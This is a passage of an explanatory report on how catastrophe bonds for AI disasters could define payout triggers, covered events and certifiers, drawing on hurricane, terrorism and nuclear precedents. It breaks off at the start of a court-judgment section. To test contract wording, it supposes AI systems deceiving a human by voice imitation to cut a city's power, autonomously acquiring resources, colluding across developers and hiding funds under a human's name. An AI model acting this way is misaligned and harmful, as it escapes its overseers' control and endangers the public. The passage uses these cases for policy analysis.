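# Payout Triggers for AI Catastrophe Bonds: Court Judgments, Measured Events and Industry-Wide Losses

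## How a catastrophe bond works and what its trigger decides

A catastrophe bond is a security that pays investors well in ordinary years, but they lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. The first ones date from the mid-1990s, after Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in 1992 and caused $27 billion of damage, of which insurance covered $15.5 billion. Eight insurance companies failed, according to the Chicago Fed's *Catastrophe Bonds* (2018). Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, could not supply enough cover for the coast, so insurers turned to the much larger pool of money in the financial markets. In 2025, investors held a record $136 billion in catastrophe bonds and related investments, together called insurance-linked securities (ILS), according to data from the broker Aon cited in Bloomberg's *Surge in Hedge Fund Money Transforms an Old Insurance Market* (2026).

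The companies that build the most capable AI models may face a similar shortage of cover. According to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, the developer Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity. Several writers have proposed catastrophe bonds to fill the gap. There is no record of AI catastrophes to show how such a bond would behave, so almost all the evidence comes from bonds on other disasters, and applying it to AI requires inference.

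### Following the money

The sponsor of a catastrophe bond is the party that wants protection. Most sponsors are insurers or reinsurers, though Disney, New York's transit authority and the Republic of Chile have also used catastrophe bonds (Braun and Kousky, 2021, *Catastrophe Bonds*). The sponsor sets up a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate company that may act as an insurer and that stays intact if the sponsor goes bankrupt. The sponsor then signs an insurance contract with the SPV, and the SPV sells bonds to investors. The investors' money becomes the collateral, held in a trust account in safe assets such as US Treasury bills.

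Each year the investors receive the collateral's earnings plus a coupon, which the sponsor pays for the protection. If the event described in the contract happens during the bond's term, typically three years, some or all of the collateral goes to the sponsor. Otherwise the investors get the collateral back at the end of the term.

Before 2008, investment banks often guaranteed the value of a catastrophe bond's collateral, and Lehman Brothers was the guarantor for four bonds when it collapsed, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Insurance-Linked Securities and Catastrophe Bonds* (2022). New issuance stopped for months and resumed only once SPVs had found safer arrangements, typically Treasury money market funds. An AI bond should likewise keep its collateral well away from technology shares, which would probably fall in an AI catastrophe, just when the sponsor needed the money.

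The Chicago Fed gives the example of Mariah Re, a three-year bond on tornadoes and severe thunderstorms in the United States that the insurer American Family Mutual sponsored in November 2010. Investors put in $100 million as collateral, and American Family paid a coupon of $6.25 million a year. The bond's attachment point, the level of loss at which it started to pay, was $825 million across the whole insurance industry. Above that level, American Family would receive one dollar for every further dollar of industry loss, until the collateral ran out when losses reached $925 million. The modelling firm AIR Worldwide was the calculation agent, the firm that applies the contract's formula to the data.

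In April and May 2011, 983 tornadoes touched down across the country. By October 31, AIR's estimate of covered losses was $836.6 million, which cost investors $11.6 million. Four weeks later, AIR reclassified a Kansas storm's losses from "non-metro" to "metro", a category that carried more weight in its estimates. The reclassification raised the total to $954.6 million, and investors lost their remaining $88.4 million.

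The trigger is the contract condition that determines whether and when collateral leaves the SPV, and how much. According to *Catastrophe Bond Triggers*, a guide from the trade publication Artemis, a trigger must rest on an event that either happened or did not, on objective and auditable data, and on wording that leaves no room for dispute. Mariah Re had a numerical threshold and an independent firm to apply it, but the outcome still depended on how that firm classified one storm.

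### One storm under four triggers

The American Academy of Actuaries illustrates how a catastrophe bond works with an invented insurer, Coastal Homeowners. Coastal wants to cover 60% of its losses between $800 million and $1 billion from any one hurricane, so its bond holds $120 million of collateral. In the third year, a hurricane costs Coastal $900 million. The bond was meant to cover 60% of the $100 million above the $800 million attachment point, or $60 million.

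Coastal's bond has an indemnity trigger, which pays according to the sponsor's own actual loss, so Coastal receives the correct payout of $60 million, but late. Coastal settles claims gradually, and two years after the bond's planned end it has paid out only $810 million. An outside actuarial firm then certifies that the claims will eventually reach $900 million, and Coastal and the investors each receive half the collateral. During those two years, called the extension period, investors cannot get their money back, and Coastal keeps paying for cover even though the storm has already happened. If the firm's estimate later proves too low, Coastal bears the difference.

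The following examples apply the other three types of trigger to the same hurricane, with invented thresholds and readings. A bond with an industry-loss trigger, or index trigger, pays when losses across all insurers pass a stated level. In the United States, an independent firm, often Property Claim Services, collects the insurers' reports and adds them up. In this example, the bond pays in full above $25 billion. The hurricane hits Coastal's stretch of shore hard but misses the large cities, so the industry total is $22 billion and Coastal receives nothing.

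With a modelled-loss trigger, the contract names a computer model of hurricane damage, and Coastal describes the houses it insures in a database before the bond goes on sale. After the storm, the calculation agent enters the storm's track and wind speeds into the model and uses the resulting loss estimate instead of the actual claims. If the model estimates Coastal's loss at $850 million, the bond pays 60% of $50 million, or $30 million.

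With a parametric trigger, the payout depends on a physical measurement rather than on losses. The bond might pay in full if weather stations in named counties record sustained winds above 130 miles per hour. If they record 134, Coastal receives the whole $120 million, twice what it needed.

| Trigger | What the contract counts | Reading for this storm | Payout | Against the $60 million needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
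| Indemnity | Coastal's own losses | $900 million | $60 million | Exact |
| Industry loss | All insurers' losses | $22 billion | Nothing | $60 million short |
| Modelled loss | A model's estimate of Coastal's losses | $850 million | $30 million | $30 million short |
| Parametric | Wind speed at named stations | 134 mph | $120 million | $60 million over |

The last column shows basis risk, the risk that the payout differs from the loss it was meant to cover. This can be a missed event, where the bond fails to pay for a real catastrophe, or a false alarm, where it pays without a covered catastrophe. Part of the spread in the table comes from the shape of the payout. The indemnity and modelled-loss versions are proportional, so the payout grows with the loss above the attachment point, while the other two are binary and pay everything or nothing. A designer can combine either shape with any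 trigger. Mariah Re, for instance, was an industry-loss bond with a proportional payout.

Indemnity triggers are the most accurate, but some bonds use other triggers because indemnity bonds pay slowly and create moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. The Chicago Fed calculated that indemnity bonds take two to three years on average to pay after a triggering loss, while industry-loss and parametric bonds take about three months. An insurer with an indemnity bond may also become laxer about whom it insures and how it handles claims, and investors have to allow for that because they cannot see its books. Industry-loss and parametric triggers reduce this risk because an insurer has almost no influence over a national loss total and none over wind speed.

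Primary insurers mostly choose indemnity triggers, because these match their losses and bring more favourable accounting. Reinsurers tend to choose industry-loss triggers, because their own portfolios resemble the industry's. Governments often choose parametric triggers, because they need cash quickly and have no insurance portfolio to measure. In the fourth quarter of 2023, indemnity bonds made up 67% of the market and industry-loss bonds 29%, according to the law firm Walkers (2024). Modelled-loss triggers have almost disappeared. An AI developer does not closely resemble any of these sponsors. Its liabilities could be concentrated in one failure of one model, which would make industry-wide losses a much poorer guide to its own losses than they are for a reinsurer.

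### How likely a payout is

Investors price a bond from its expected loss, the average share of the collateral that they lose in a year. For a proportional bond that begins to pay at a loss of A and runs out at a loss of E, it is the average, across that range, of the chance that losses exceed each level:

expected loss = 1/(E − A) × ∫ P(loss > x) dx, for x from A to E

Coastal has a 1.11% chance each year of a hurricane costing more than $800 million, and a 1.00% chance of one costing more than $1 billion. The expected loss lies between the two, at roughly 1.05% a year. For a binary bond that pays out its full principal, the expected loss is the yearly chance that the trigger is met.

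For hurricanes, these probabilities come from models that simulate storms against a database of insured property, because the worst storms are too rare for historical records to give reliable estimates. No equivalent model for AI has a track record, which is probably why neither of the proposals below includes a modelled-loss trigger. Any expected loss for an AI bond is therefore a judgement for now.

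### Two proposals for AI

Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil give the more detailed account of triggers in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026). In their proposal, the developer replaces the insurer as sponsor and pays the coupon, which they put at 10–14% of the collateral a year, with a surcharge that would depend on an independent assessment of the developer's safety practices. An SPV holds the investors' money as usual.

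They name three candidate triggers. A court's award of damages would be accurate but would leave victims without compensation and investors in doubt for a long time. This is a form of indemnity trigger, since it follows the developer's own liability. A parametric trigger, tied to a measurable event, would be faster. Their example is an AI system autonomously gaining access to resources above some threshold, but it is hard to know which measurements reliably indicate a catastrophe. The third candidate, a threshold for AI-attributed losses across the industry, avoids arguments over which company was at fault but weakens each company's incentive to be careful.

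Reti and Weil suspect that the most practical early design would combine two triggers. The collateral would move into escrow when a specified technical failure was detected, and would be released when a court confirmed liability. They expect early bonds to use several structures and the market to select among them.

A second academic proposal, for "AI risk bonds", also appeared in 2026 and takes almost the opposite approach to triggers. The bonds are aimed at documented cases in which a present-day system departs from its stated objectives or safety policies and causes harm, rather than at extreme disasters. The proponents decline to list triggers, arguing that if developers cannot foresee how their own systems will go wrong, no regulator or scholar can, and that a fixed list would soon be out of date. Each developer would instead write its own trigger before the sale, and accredited auditors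 would assess it. Investors would demand a higher yield, or refuse to buy, if they found the trigger too lenient, too narrow or too vague.

A small economic model supports the proposal. An investor chooses between a safe asset that returns r and a bond that returns R, unless the AI system's impact is so harmful that it crosses the trigger threshold, in which case the investor loses everything. Write F for the chance of that and a for the investor's aversion to risk. The investor is indifferent between the two assets when

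1 − e^(−ar) = (1 − F) × (1 − e^(−aR))

The left side is fixed, so a higher F requires a higher R. As in ordinary bond pricing, the yield rises with the likelihood of a payout. But the same equation undercuts the claim about narrow triggers. A narrower trigger fires less often, which lowers F and therefore the yield. Investors have no financial reason to object to a bond that will rarely pay out, and it costs the developer less. The people whom the AI system might injure do have a reason to object, but they are not party to the sale.

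In the model, investors charge more when they are less certain how the AI system will behave. The model assumes a threshold that everyone understands, so it does not cover unclear wording, but investors would probably also charge more for wording that a court or an arbitrator might read against them. This pricing would push developers towards clear triggers but not towards broad ones. The difference would matter most if regulators required developers to hold a minimum amount of catastrophe bond cover, a possibility Reti and Weil raise. Unless the rule also fixed how broad the trigger must be, a developer could comply with a bond that almost never pays.

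The proposals also differ on who receives the money. In an ordinary catastrophe bond, the sponsor receives it and uses it to cover its own losses. Reti and Weil write that the collateral would be released "to fund payouts" but do not name a payee, although their concern about uncompensated victims implies that the money should eventually reach victims. Under the AI risk bond, victims are compensated directly from the escrowed capital, and its proponents expect this to spare victims long litigation.

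The choice of payee matters if the catastrophe bankrupts the developer. The SPV protects the collateral from the sponsor's bankruptcy only until it pays the money out. Money paid to an insolvent developer could be shared among all its creditors unless the contract reserves it for victims. Paying victims directly avoids this problem, but someone must then decide who counts as a victim and how much each is owed, which is much of the work a court would otherwise do.

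Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, are less enthusiastic about catastrophe bonds. They list them as one of four possible ways to cover AI catastrophes, alongside a mutual insurer owned by the developers, special liability rules and government backstops. They note that the protection is expensive because every dollar of cover needs a dollar of collateral, and that such bonds supply only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market. They also doubt that bond prices would reveal much about AI risk, since developers know far more than investors do and someone must still pay for a costly assessment before the bond can be sold. Reti and Weil more hopefully argue that even a failed sale would be informative, because it would suggest a higher risk than developers or regulators had assumed. But a failed sale might equally mean that investors could not understand the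 trigger.

### No AI bond yet, and an invented one

No AI catastrophe bond appears to have reached the market by December 2026. In September, Evans (2026), in *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time*, reported that no new cyber catastrophe bonds had been issued so far that year in the standard format for sales to large institutions, and that Brittany Baker of the cyber modelling firm CyberCube saw AI risk as a future factor. Two weeks later, Willard (2026), in *Deploying ILS capital into cyber, AI, data centres requires right fund structures*, described AI as an emerging exposure that still had to be matched with investors' capital. A small private placement may have gone unnoticed, but these articles would probably have mentioned a public AI bond if one existed.

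Catastrophe bonds can also cover man-made disasters. In mid-2026 the insurer AXA XL obtained $67.5 million of protection from a bond that includes US terrorism risk. *AXA XL's new catastrophe bond is the first ever to cover US terrorism risk* (Evans, 2026) identified it as the first to do so. Terrorism, like AI failure, involves human decisions, which weather models cannot simulate.

There is no real AI bond to examine, so the triggers are compared here using an invented one. A developer sponsors the bond, which has $500 million of collateral and a three-year term and pays out in full when triggered. The yearly chance of a covered catastrophe is 2%. The figures are illustrative, but the $500 million matches the upper estimate of initial collateral in the AI Frontiers proposal, and the 2% matches its expected loss.

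With a perfect trigger, the expected loss is 2% of $500 million, or $10 million a year. The chance of a payout during the three years is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%.

Suppose that the trigger misses one catastrophe in four and fires by mistake in 1% of the years without one. The yearly chance of a genuine payout is then 0.02 × 0.75, or 1.5%, and the chance of a false alarm is 0.98 × 0.01, or just under 1%. The expected loss rises to about $12.4 million a year, so investors will want a larger coupon, even though the developer has a quarter less protection against real catastrophes. About two payouts in five would be false alarms, even with an error rate of 1%, because years without a catastrophe outnumber the others by 49 to one.

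## Defining the covered event and choosing who certifies it

The error rates in the last example assume that someone can decide afterward whether a disaster was a covered catastrophe. Nobody disputes that a hurricane was a hurricane, but an AI disaster could look at first like a criminal hack, an operator's mistake or an ordinary software fault. The developer, the investors and the victims would all stand to gain or lose money depending on how it was described.

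Every type of trigger needs a definition of the covered event, as a reader of Reti and Weil's proposal pointed out in a comment on the AI Frontiers newsletter. A court award must both concern a covered kind of event and reach a covered amount. A measured event, such as an AI controlling resources, needs a definition of control. An industry-wide total needs a rule for which damage to include. Reti and Weil's article in AI Frontiers does not define "AI-attributed" losses or name anyone who would apply a definition.

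Another reader objected that the catastrophes people fear most would leave no courts, no way to measure the event and no industry. The objection is fair, because a bond can help only after disasters that leave courts, banks and investigators working. The covered event should be defined with those disasters in mind.

### What the wording has to settle

A first draft for the example bond might release the $500 million if a single event caused by the developer's AI model kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. Both thresholds come from the definition of catastrophic risk in SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most capable AI models. Apart from these numbers, the draft's wording is unclear.

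Property damage is too narrow a measure of harm. An AI agent that froze card payments for a week could cost shops billions of dollars without damaging any property, and under the draft the bond would pay nothing. Counting every kind of economic loss would cover this case, but nobody audits such totals. Insured losses are easier to add up because insurers keep records of claims, but they can badly understate harm to people. The Boston Marathon bombing of 2013 killed three people and injured more than 260, but the insured losses that counted under the federal terrorism programme came to $2.1 million. A trigger therefore needs separate thresholds for financial losses and casualties, and reaching either one should be enough for the bond to pay.

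The whole payout can depend on what counts as "a single event". Suppose criminals use an AI agent to break into 400 companies over six weeks, at a cost of $5 million to each. The losses total $2 billion, twice the threshold, if all the break-ins count as one event, but each loss is far below the threshold if they count separately. Reinsurance contracts often use a time window to group losses, but if these losses were spread evenly over the 42 days, a 72-hour window would include only about $143 million of them.

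Grouping losses by time window works for storms because storms end. For AI, it would probably be better to group losses by common cause, such as the same flaw in the same version of a model. However, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* that a failure in one widely used model could produce losses at many companies at once. A common-cause rule might therefore add up thousands of minor complaints until they counted as a catastrophe. Requiring a minimum loss per victim would exclude those complaints.

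The developer will want a broad definition of which losses count as one event, and investors will want a narrow one, so the contract has to set the definition before the bond is sold. The insurers of the World Trade Center spent years in court over whether the attack by two hijacked aircraft was one occurrence or two, with about $3.5 billion of cover for each occurrence. After trials in 2004, the attack counted as one occurrence for some insurers and two for others, depending on their policy wording.

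It may also be unclear whose model was involved. Customers retrain models, connect them to other companies' software and run them as agents. A developer may publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or lose them to a thief. Investors could reasonably refuse to cover a model that a stranger has retrained, because they priced the bond on the developer's safety measures, not the stranger's. Whether to cover stolen models is a harder question, because excluding them would preserve the developer's incentive to guard them but leave one of the more plausible routes to a catastrophe uncovered.

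### How close the link to AI must be

An AI system can be the cause of a loss, the tool someone used to cause it, the product that failed, or part of the background. Leung and colleagues use these four roles to show why existing insurance policies leave so much doubt about whether they cover AI losses. In a bond's trigger, the phrase that links the AI to the harm determines how many of these roles are covered.

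"Caused by" usually means that the AI must be the main or most direct cause, so a later, deliberate human act can break the chain of causation. "Arising out of" is looser, and American courts often accept a fairly weak connection. Insurers use it to exclude AI from policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, uses it in an exclusion for generative AI. In a bond's trigger, the same phrase would work against investors because more events would lead to a payout.

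Lawyers call "would not have happened without" the but-for test. The test is whether the harm would still have occurred in an otherwise identical world without the AI.

The reader on AI Frontiers raised four situations that any wording has to handle: an AI tricks a human into helping it, a human helps it willingly, AIs from different developers work together, and a person sets off a biological weapon that AI helped to obtain. The table shows how each of the three phrases would likely apply to an invented example of each situation, though courts would not all agree.

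| Case | "Caused by" | "Arising out of" | "Would not have happened without" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI imitates a manager's voice and tricks an engineer into cutting power to a city | Probably met | Met | Met |
| An employee knowingly gives an AI the passwords for the same attack | Doubtful | Met | Met if the AI's part was necessary |
| AI agents from two developers carry out the attack together | Unclear for both | Met for both | Met for both if each was necessary, for neither if one would have been enough |
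| A person follows a model's advice to make a pathogen, then releases it | Probably not met | Probably met | Depends on what the person could have done alone |

The engineer was deceived and did not choose the outcome, so the loss can still be attributed to the AI. Because the employee did choose it, investors could argue under "caused by" wording that the employee was the real cause, and the bond might not pay for an attack that an AI had planned and mostly carried out.

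If two AI agents attack together and either could have blacked out the city alone, neither counts as a cause under the but-for test, because the city would still have lost power without that agent's attack. In the pathogen case, the certifier must judge the abilities of a person who may be dead or unwilling to talk, and guess what that person would have found in textbooks without the AI.

The choice of phrase also changes the price. Suppose a covered catastrophe has a 2% yearly chance, and a disaster of the same size in which AI played a trivial part, such as editing the attackers' emails, has an independent 5% chance. If "arising out of" covers both, the yearly chance of a payout is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95, or 6.9%. The expected loss rises from $10 million to $34.5 million a year, and most of the increase comes from disasters that have little to do with the developer's safety. Suppose instead that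 half of the covered catastrophes involve a willing human and "caused by" excludes them. The expected loss then falls from $10 million to $5 million a year, but the developer loses half its protection.

SB 53 takes a middle course. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers models that "materially contribute" to the harm but excludes information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere. Investors would therefore still take the loss even if there was a willing helper, but not if the model only repeated a textbook. The European Union's AI Act is broader, defining a serious incident to include harm to which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads. For a bond, material contribution looks like the best of these standards. Somebody must still judge what is material, but they can do so from evidence about what the model did, without working out what would have happened if it had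 not existed.

The bond terms also need a rule for attacks that involve several developers' models. If five developers each had a $500 million bond and their models all contributed materially to one disaster, full payment on every bond would release $2.5 billion. Victims of a very large disaster might need that much, but investors in the most careful developer's bond could lose everything over a small contribution. Paying in proportion to each model's contribution would be fairer to those investors, but the certifier would have to set percentages that no instrument can measure.

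Measured triggers raise these questions too. The same reader asked what would happen if an AI's money sat in a fund under the name of a human who obeyed it. A trigger based only on legal ownership would miss this, so it would have to depend on who actually directs the money. Establishing that takes an investigation, and a measured trigger would lose much of its speed.

### One standard definition or one per bond

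A standard definition could start from the Critical AI Occurrence, a legal category that Trout (2024) proposes in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The criteria might include an amount of money, particular technical failures, particular threats such as chemical or biological weapons, and the people or objects affected, such as critical infrastructure.

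The category comes from a plan for liability law modelled on the rules for nuclear power. The developer alone would be liable for these occurrences, even without fault, up to a cap. It would have to carry insurance for the full capped amount. Making the developer solely liable would remove many arguments over whether the developer, the customer or the user was responsible, but it would not help when models from several developers acted together.

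Two features of the definition would need changing before a bond could use it. The first is the phrase "easily could have caused", which covers near misses. Including them makes sense in a safety regime because investigators can learn from them, but a bond with this wording would pay a developer $500 million for coming close to a disaster. A near miss could instead raise the coupon or oblige the developer to disclose what went wrong.

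The definition should also state whether an event must meet all the criteria or any one of them. If an event must involve both a technical failure and a large loss, the definition excludes cases where a model works as designed and gives a competent answer to someone building a weapon. The loss threshold should be mandatory, and the type of failure should serve only as evidence that AI contributed materially.

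A developer that writes its own definition could fit it to its products, since a company that sells coding agents faces different dangers from one that sells models for biology. The developer could also revise the wording with each new bond. The earlier objection still applies, however, because a narrow trigger costs the developer less and the public is not party to the sale. Separate definitions would also make prices hard to compare. If one bond had a coupon of 10% and another 14%, the gap might reflect a difference in safety or only in wording.

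With a standard definition, each ruling would guide the next, and a regulator that required developers to hold cover would know what that cover included. But one badly worded phrase would affect every bond at once. A sensible compromise would standardize the harm thresholds, the causal wording and the rule for grouping losses, and let each developer list its models and choose the amount of cover. The standard text could change for new bonds every year or two, since most catastrophe bonds last only three years.

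### When a government official certifies

The closest precedent for official certification is the US terrorism insurance programme, which Congress created in 2002 after insurers stopped covering terrorism. The government shares insurers' losses from an act of terrorism only if the Secretary of the Treasury certifies the act. Many private policies and reinsurance contracts also use that certification to define terrorism, so the programme shows what can happen when a private contract depends on an official's decision.

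GAO's *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (2020), a review by Congress's audit agency, describes two tests for certifying an act of terrorism. The act must be violent or dangerous, cause damage in the United States or certain places outside it, and be part of an effort to coerce the population or the government. It must also cause more than $5 million of insured losses in the covered types of insurance. The Treasury Secretary must consult the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security before certifying.

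Treasury officials begin with a private review and may end it without telling anyone. If the Secretary opens a formal review, Treasury has 30 days to publish a notice. Once the Secretary concludes that the act meets the tests, the consultation should follow within 30 days. Treasury must announce a decision within five business days of making it. There is no deadline for opening the formal review or for finishing the main part of it.

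Groups representing insurers, brokers and buyers of terrorism cover had asked for certification deadlines of 45 to 90 days. The Treasury Department's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program; Certification* (2016) explains why it did not set a deadline. If an airliner crashed into the ocean, the Secretary might have to wait months or years for the black box to learn whether the cause was terrorism or a mechanical fault. If somebody put a carcinogen into a city's water, the losses might take years to pass the $5 million threshold for certification. The Secretary cannot delegate the decision, no court may review it, and insurers and policyholders cannot force the Secretary to make it.

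Both of Treasury's examples have close AI counterparts. Investigators may need months to recover an agent's logs and work out whether it acted on its own or on instructions, and the damage from corrupted software may surface slowly.

The Boston bombing showed how an open-ended process can leave insurers uncertain. Some insurers and industry groups saw it as a clear terrorist attack. Treasury reviewed it but did not disclose the review. Insurance Journal's *Treasury Hasn’t Determined Boston Bombing Was ‘Act of Terrorism’ Under TRIA* (2014) reports that, seventeen months after the attack, a spokesperson would say only that the Secretary "has not determined" that there had been an act of terrorism. This could mean that the answer was no, or that there was no answer yet. State insurance officials later told GAO that losses in the relevant types of insurance had reached only $2.1 million, well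 short of the threshold.

Businesses that had bought terrorism cover could not collect on it without a certificate. One owner lost a $9,000 claim and cancelled the cover, WGBH reported. Businesses without terrorism cover worried that a certificate would let insurers refuse their claims, because ordinary policies generally exclude terrorism, according to a letter from the risk managers' association RIMS quoted in Claims Journal (2023). Both groups were unsure whether they would be paid while the certifier stayed silent, and RIMS asked for a deadline of 60 to 90 days for the decision, according to Insurance Journal's *Boston Bombing Lesson* (2015).

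Britain's terrorism programme has such a deadline. Its Treasury must decide within 21 days of a formal request. In 2015 it raised the limit from 10 days to give the police more time. In the United States, a House committee report (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) describes a bill that would require a final decision within 90 days of Treasury's public notice. Congress chose the Senate's bill, which differed from the House's and extends the programme to 2034. Hemenway (2026) reported in *Extension of Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Heads to President's Desk* that it went to the president in December.

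Even the House's 90-day deadline would not have helped after the Boston Marathon bombing, because it runs from a notice that Treasury publishes only after opening a formal review, and Treasury never opened one. An AI bond's deadline should run from the date either side files a request, as it does in Britain.

Treasury had never certified an act of terrorism by September 2026 (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*), although the federal programme has made terrorism insurance available for more than two decades. GAO found signs that the certification process might not run smoothly. Justice Department officials said that, when asked, they supply information within 24 hours of an event. But the responsible office at Homeland Security did not think that supplying such information was its job, although Treasury was counting on it.

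The main advantage of having an official certify the event for an AI bond is the official's access to intelligence and criminal investigations. But a private contract cannot oblige a cabinet member to decide whether an event meets its terms, so the bond would have to use decisions the official makes for other reasons and on another timetable. The official might also hesitate to blame a company that the government relies on, or be too quick to blame one it has quarrelled with.

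If the developer kept paying a coupon of 12%, the middle of Reti and Weil's range, each year of waiting for the certifier's decision would cost it $60 million, and investors could not get their money back in the meantime. The contract should therefore require a yes-or-no decision by a fixed date and name a substitute certifier in case the first misses it.

### When a regulator applies numerical tests

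American nuclear law gives a similar task to a specialist regulator, with numerical criteria to apply. The Price-Anderson Act, which governs liability for nuclear accidents, defines an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence" as a substantial offsite release of radioactive material or radiation that has caused, or will probably cause, substantial offsite damage. For commercial reactors, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether an event qualifies. As with terrorism, the decision is final and no court may review it.

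The NRC's regulations set numerical thresholds for both uses of "substantial". A release qualifies if, for example, somebody outside the site could receive a whole-body dose of 20 rem, several times the yearly limit for a nuclear worker. Damage qualifies if radiation kills or hospitalizes five people within 30 days, or if total losses reach $5 million. An accident must meet both the release test and the damage test. The NRC can begin the process itself, and affected people, operators and insurers can petition it to do so, which is more than Treasury allows.

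The NRC applied these rules to the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979, the worst in the history of American commercial nuclear power. Part of a reactor core in Pennsylvania melted, and many families left the area. In April 1980, the NRC found that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. Its economic cost far exceeded $5 million, but it failed the radiation test because the highest dose that anyone outside the plant could have received was estimated at below 0.1 rem, less than a two-hundredth of the threshold.

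Insurers still gave evacuated families money for living expenses within days, settled a class action for $25 million in 1981, and eventually spent about $71 million in total on claims and legal costs. They could do this because the insurance can pay whatever the NRC finds. The NRC's finding determines only whether the operator must give up certain legal defences, which makes it easier for victims to win in court. For Boston's businesses, by contrast, the terrorism certificate decided whether their policies applied at all.

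This suggests limiting the certificate's role in an AI bond where possible. If a certificate alone releases $500 million, the parties will bring every dispute about the disaster into the certification decision. A finding could instead lock the collateral or make liability easier to prove, while a separate test sets the payout.

The NRC took a year to decide, but its numerical tests made the decision easy to defend. AI has no equivalent of radiation dose. A regulator could count deaths, dollar losses or hours of outage, but those figures measure the harm, not the AI's part in it. A regulator that had supervised the developer or allowed the model onto the market might also be reluctant to find that the model had caused a catastrophe.

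### Independent evaluators and expert panels

An independent evaluator is a specialist organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. It could read an agent's logs, rerun the model in similar conditions and judge whether the observed behaviour was likely, which few officials could do. But it depends on developers for access and often for income. An evaluator that had assessed the model before its release would be an especially poor choice, because a finding that the model caused a disaster would discredit its own work. Investors would want an evaluator that had played no part in rating the developer and whose fee did not depend on its finding.

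A panel could spread these conflicts among several people. The market for credit derivatives, which pay out when a borrower defaults, has used panels since 2009. A committee of banks and investment firms votes on whether a default has occurred, and its decision binds contracts across the market. A decision normally needs 12 of the 15 votes, and if no answer gets that many, outside reviewers decide. Many members trade the contracts they rule on, so conflicts remain, though they partly offset one another.

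Developers would be natural members of an AI panel because they know most about the technology, but they would also have the most reason to protect one another or damage a rival. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, addresses the same problem in a proposal to have experts, including developers, estimate AI risks to set the fees for a government scheme. Trout suggests a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer, and the method rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. This can encourage honest estimates when nobody can check the truth, but it would be much weaker on a certification panel, where a member might have hundreds of millions of dollars at stake and only a small reward for candour.

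A panel seems the most practical certifier for a private bond, provided that an independent evaluator supplies the technical findings and developers advise without voting. Unlike an official or a regulator, panel members would sign a contract requiring them to decide by a set date. The calculation agent would apply the payout formula only after the panel had classified the event.

### Where the evidence would come from

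A panel would need evidence to judge an AI disaster, and most of it would be on the developer's computers. New laws require developers to report some of it. California's SB 53 covers critical safety incidents, which include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and injuries or deaths after a developer loses control of a model. Developers have 15 days to report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

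These reports would give a panel an early, dated account from the company that knows most about the incident. The panel would still have to decide whether the developer's model caused the harm, because a developer can report an incident without accepting that it did. The reporting periods also start only when the developer discovers the incident or concludes that one has occurred, so a slow investigation can delay the report.

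The bond contract could require the developer to give the panel a copy of each report on the day it is filed. Otherwise the panel might never see the reports, because California exempts them from its public records law and plans to publish only anonymous summaries, and EU officials must protect trade secrets. Those rules restrict the authorities and do not generally prevent a developer from sharing its own copy.

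As sponsor, the developer would want to prove that its model caused a catastrophe, because that would release $500 million, but as a defendant it would want to prove the opposite. Which incentive was stronger would depend on the size of the lawsuits, and either could lead the developer to distort the evidence. If the developer withheld records, cancelling the payout would also punish the victims. A better penalty would be to let the panel assume that the missing records were unfavourable to the developer's position.

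Some outside evaluators already work inside AI developers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

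People in these positions could tell a panel what the developer knew before a disaster and whether its safeguards were running, and could help preserve the logs. They might be unable to investigate events on a customer's or victim's systems, which their agreements may not cover. Redactions could also hide the cause, since the passage a developer most wants to remove may be the one that identifies the failure. A bond would need its own access agreement that lets the panel read unredacted reports in confidence and prevents the evaluators' access from ending during an investigation.

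Investors could also test the definition and the panel before buying the bond, using an exercise like the one in the terrorism programme. Every year, Treasury officials describe an imaginary attack in detail, and insurers estimate what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose a similar exercise for AI, and put the cost of the terrorism programme at only $4 million to $7 million a year.

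Carpenter and colleagues want to use such scenarios to estimate losses, but a bond's panel could also use them to practise its rulings. If an AI model had helped to write the malware but had nothing to do with the plane, the panel would have to decide whether this was one event or two, whether the model's contribution was material, and which losses to count. The bond's sale documents could include the panel's rulings on a dozen such cases, including the four in the table. Investors would then price the bond based on how the panel interprets the wording as well as on the wording itself.

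## Paying when a court awards damages

Under a court-judgment trigger, the bond pays when a court has ordered the developer to pay damages for a covered event. Courts already have a procedure for deciding who caused a harm and what it cost, so a court could decide much of what the panel would otherwise have to. But the procedure is slow, and most cases end before a verdict.

### From harm to payout

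In one of the earlier cases, an AI imitates a manager's voice and tricks an engineer into cutting power to a city. Suppose patients die when hospital generators fail, a factory's furnaces crack as they cool, and thousands of shops close for a week. The victims sue the developer for negligence, the usual American claim for harm caused by carelessness.

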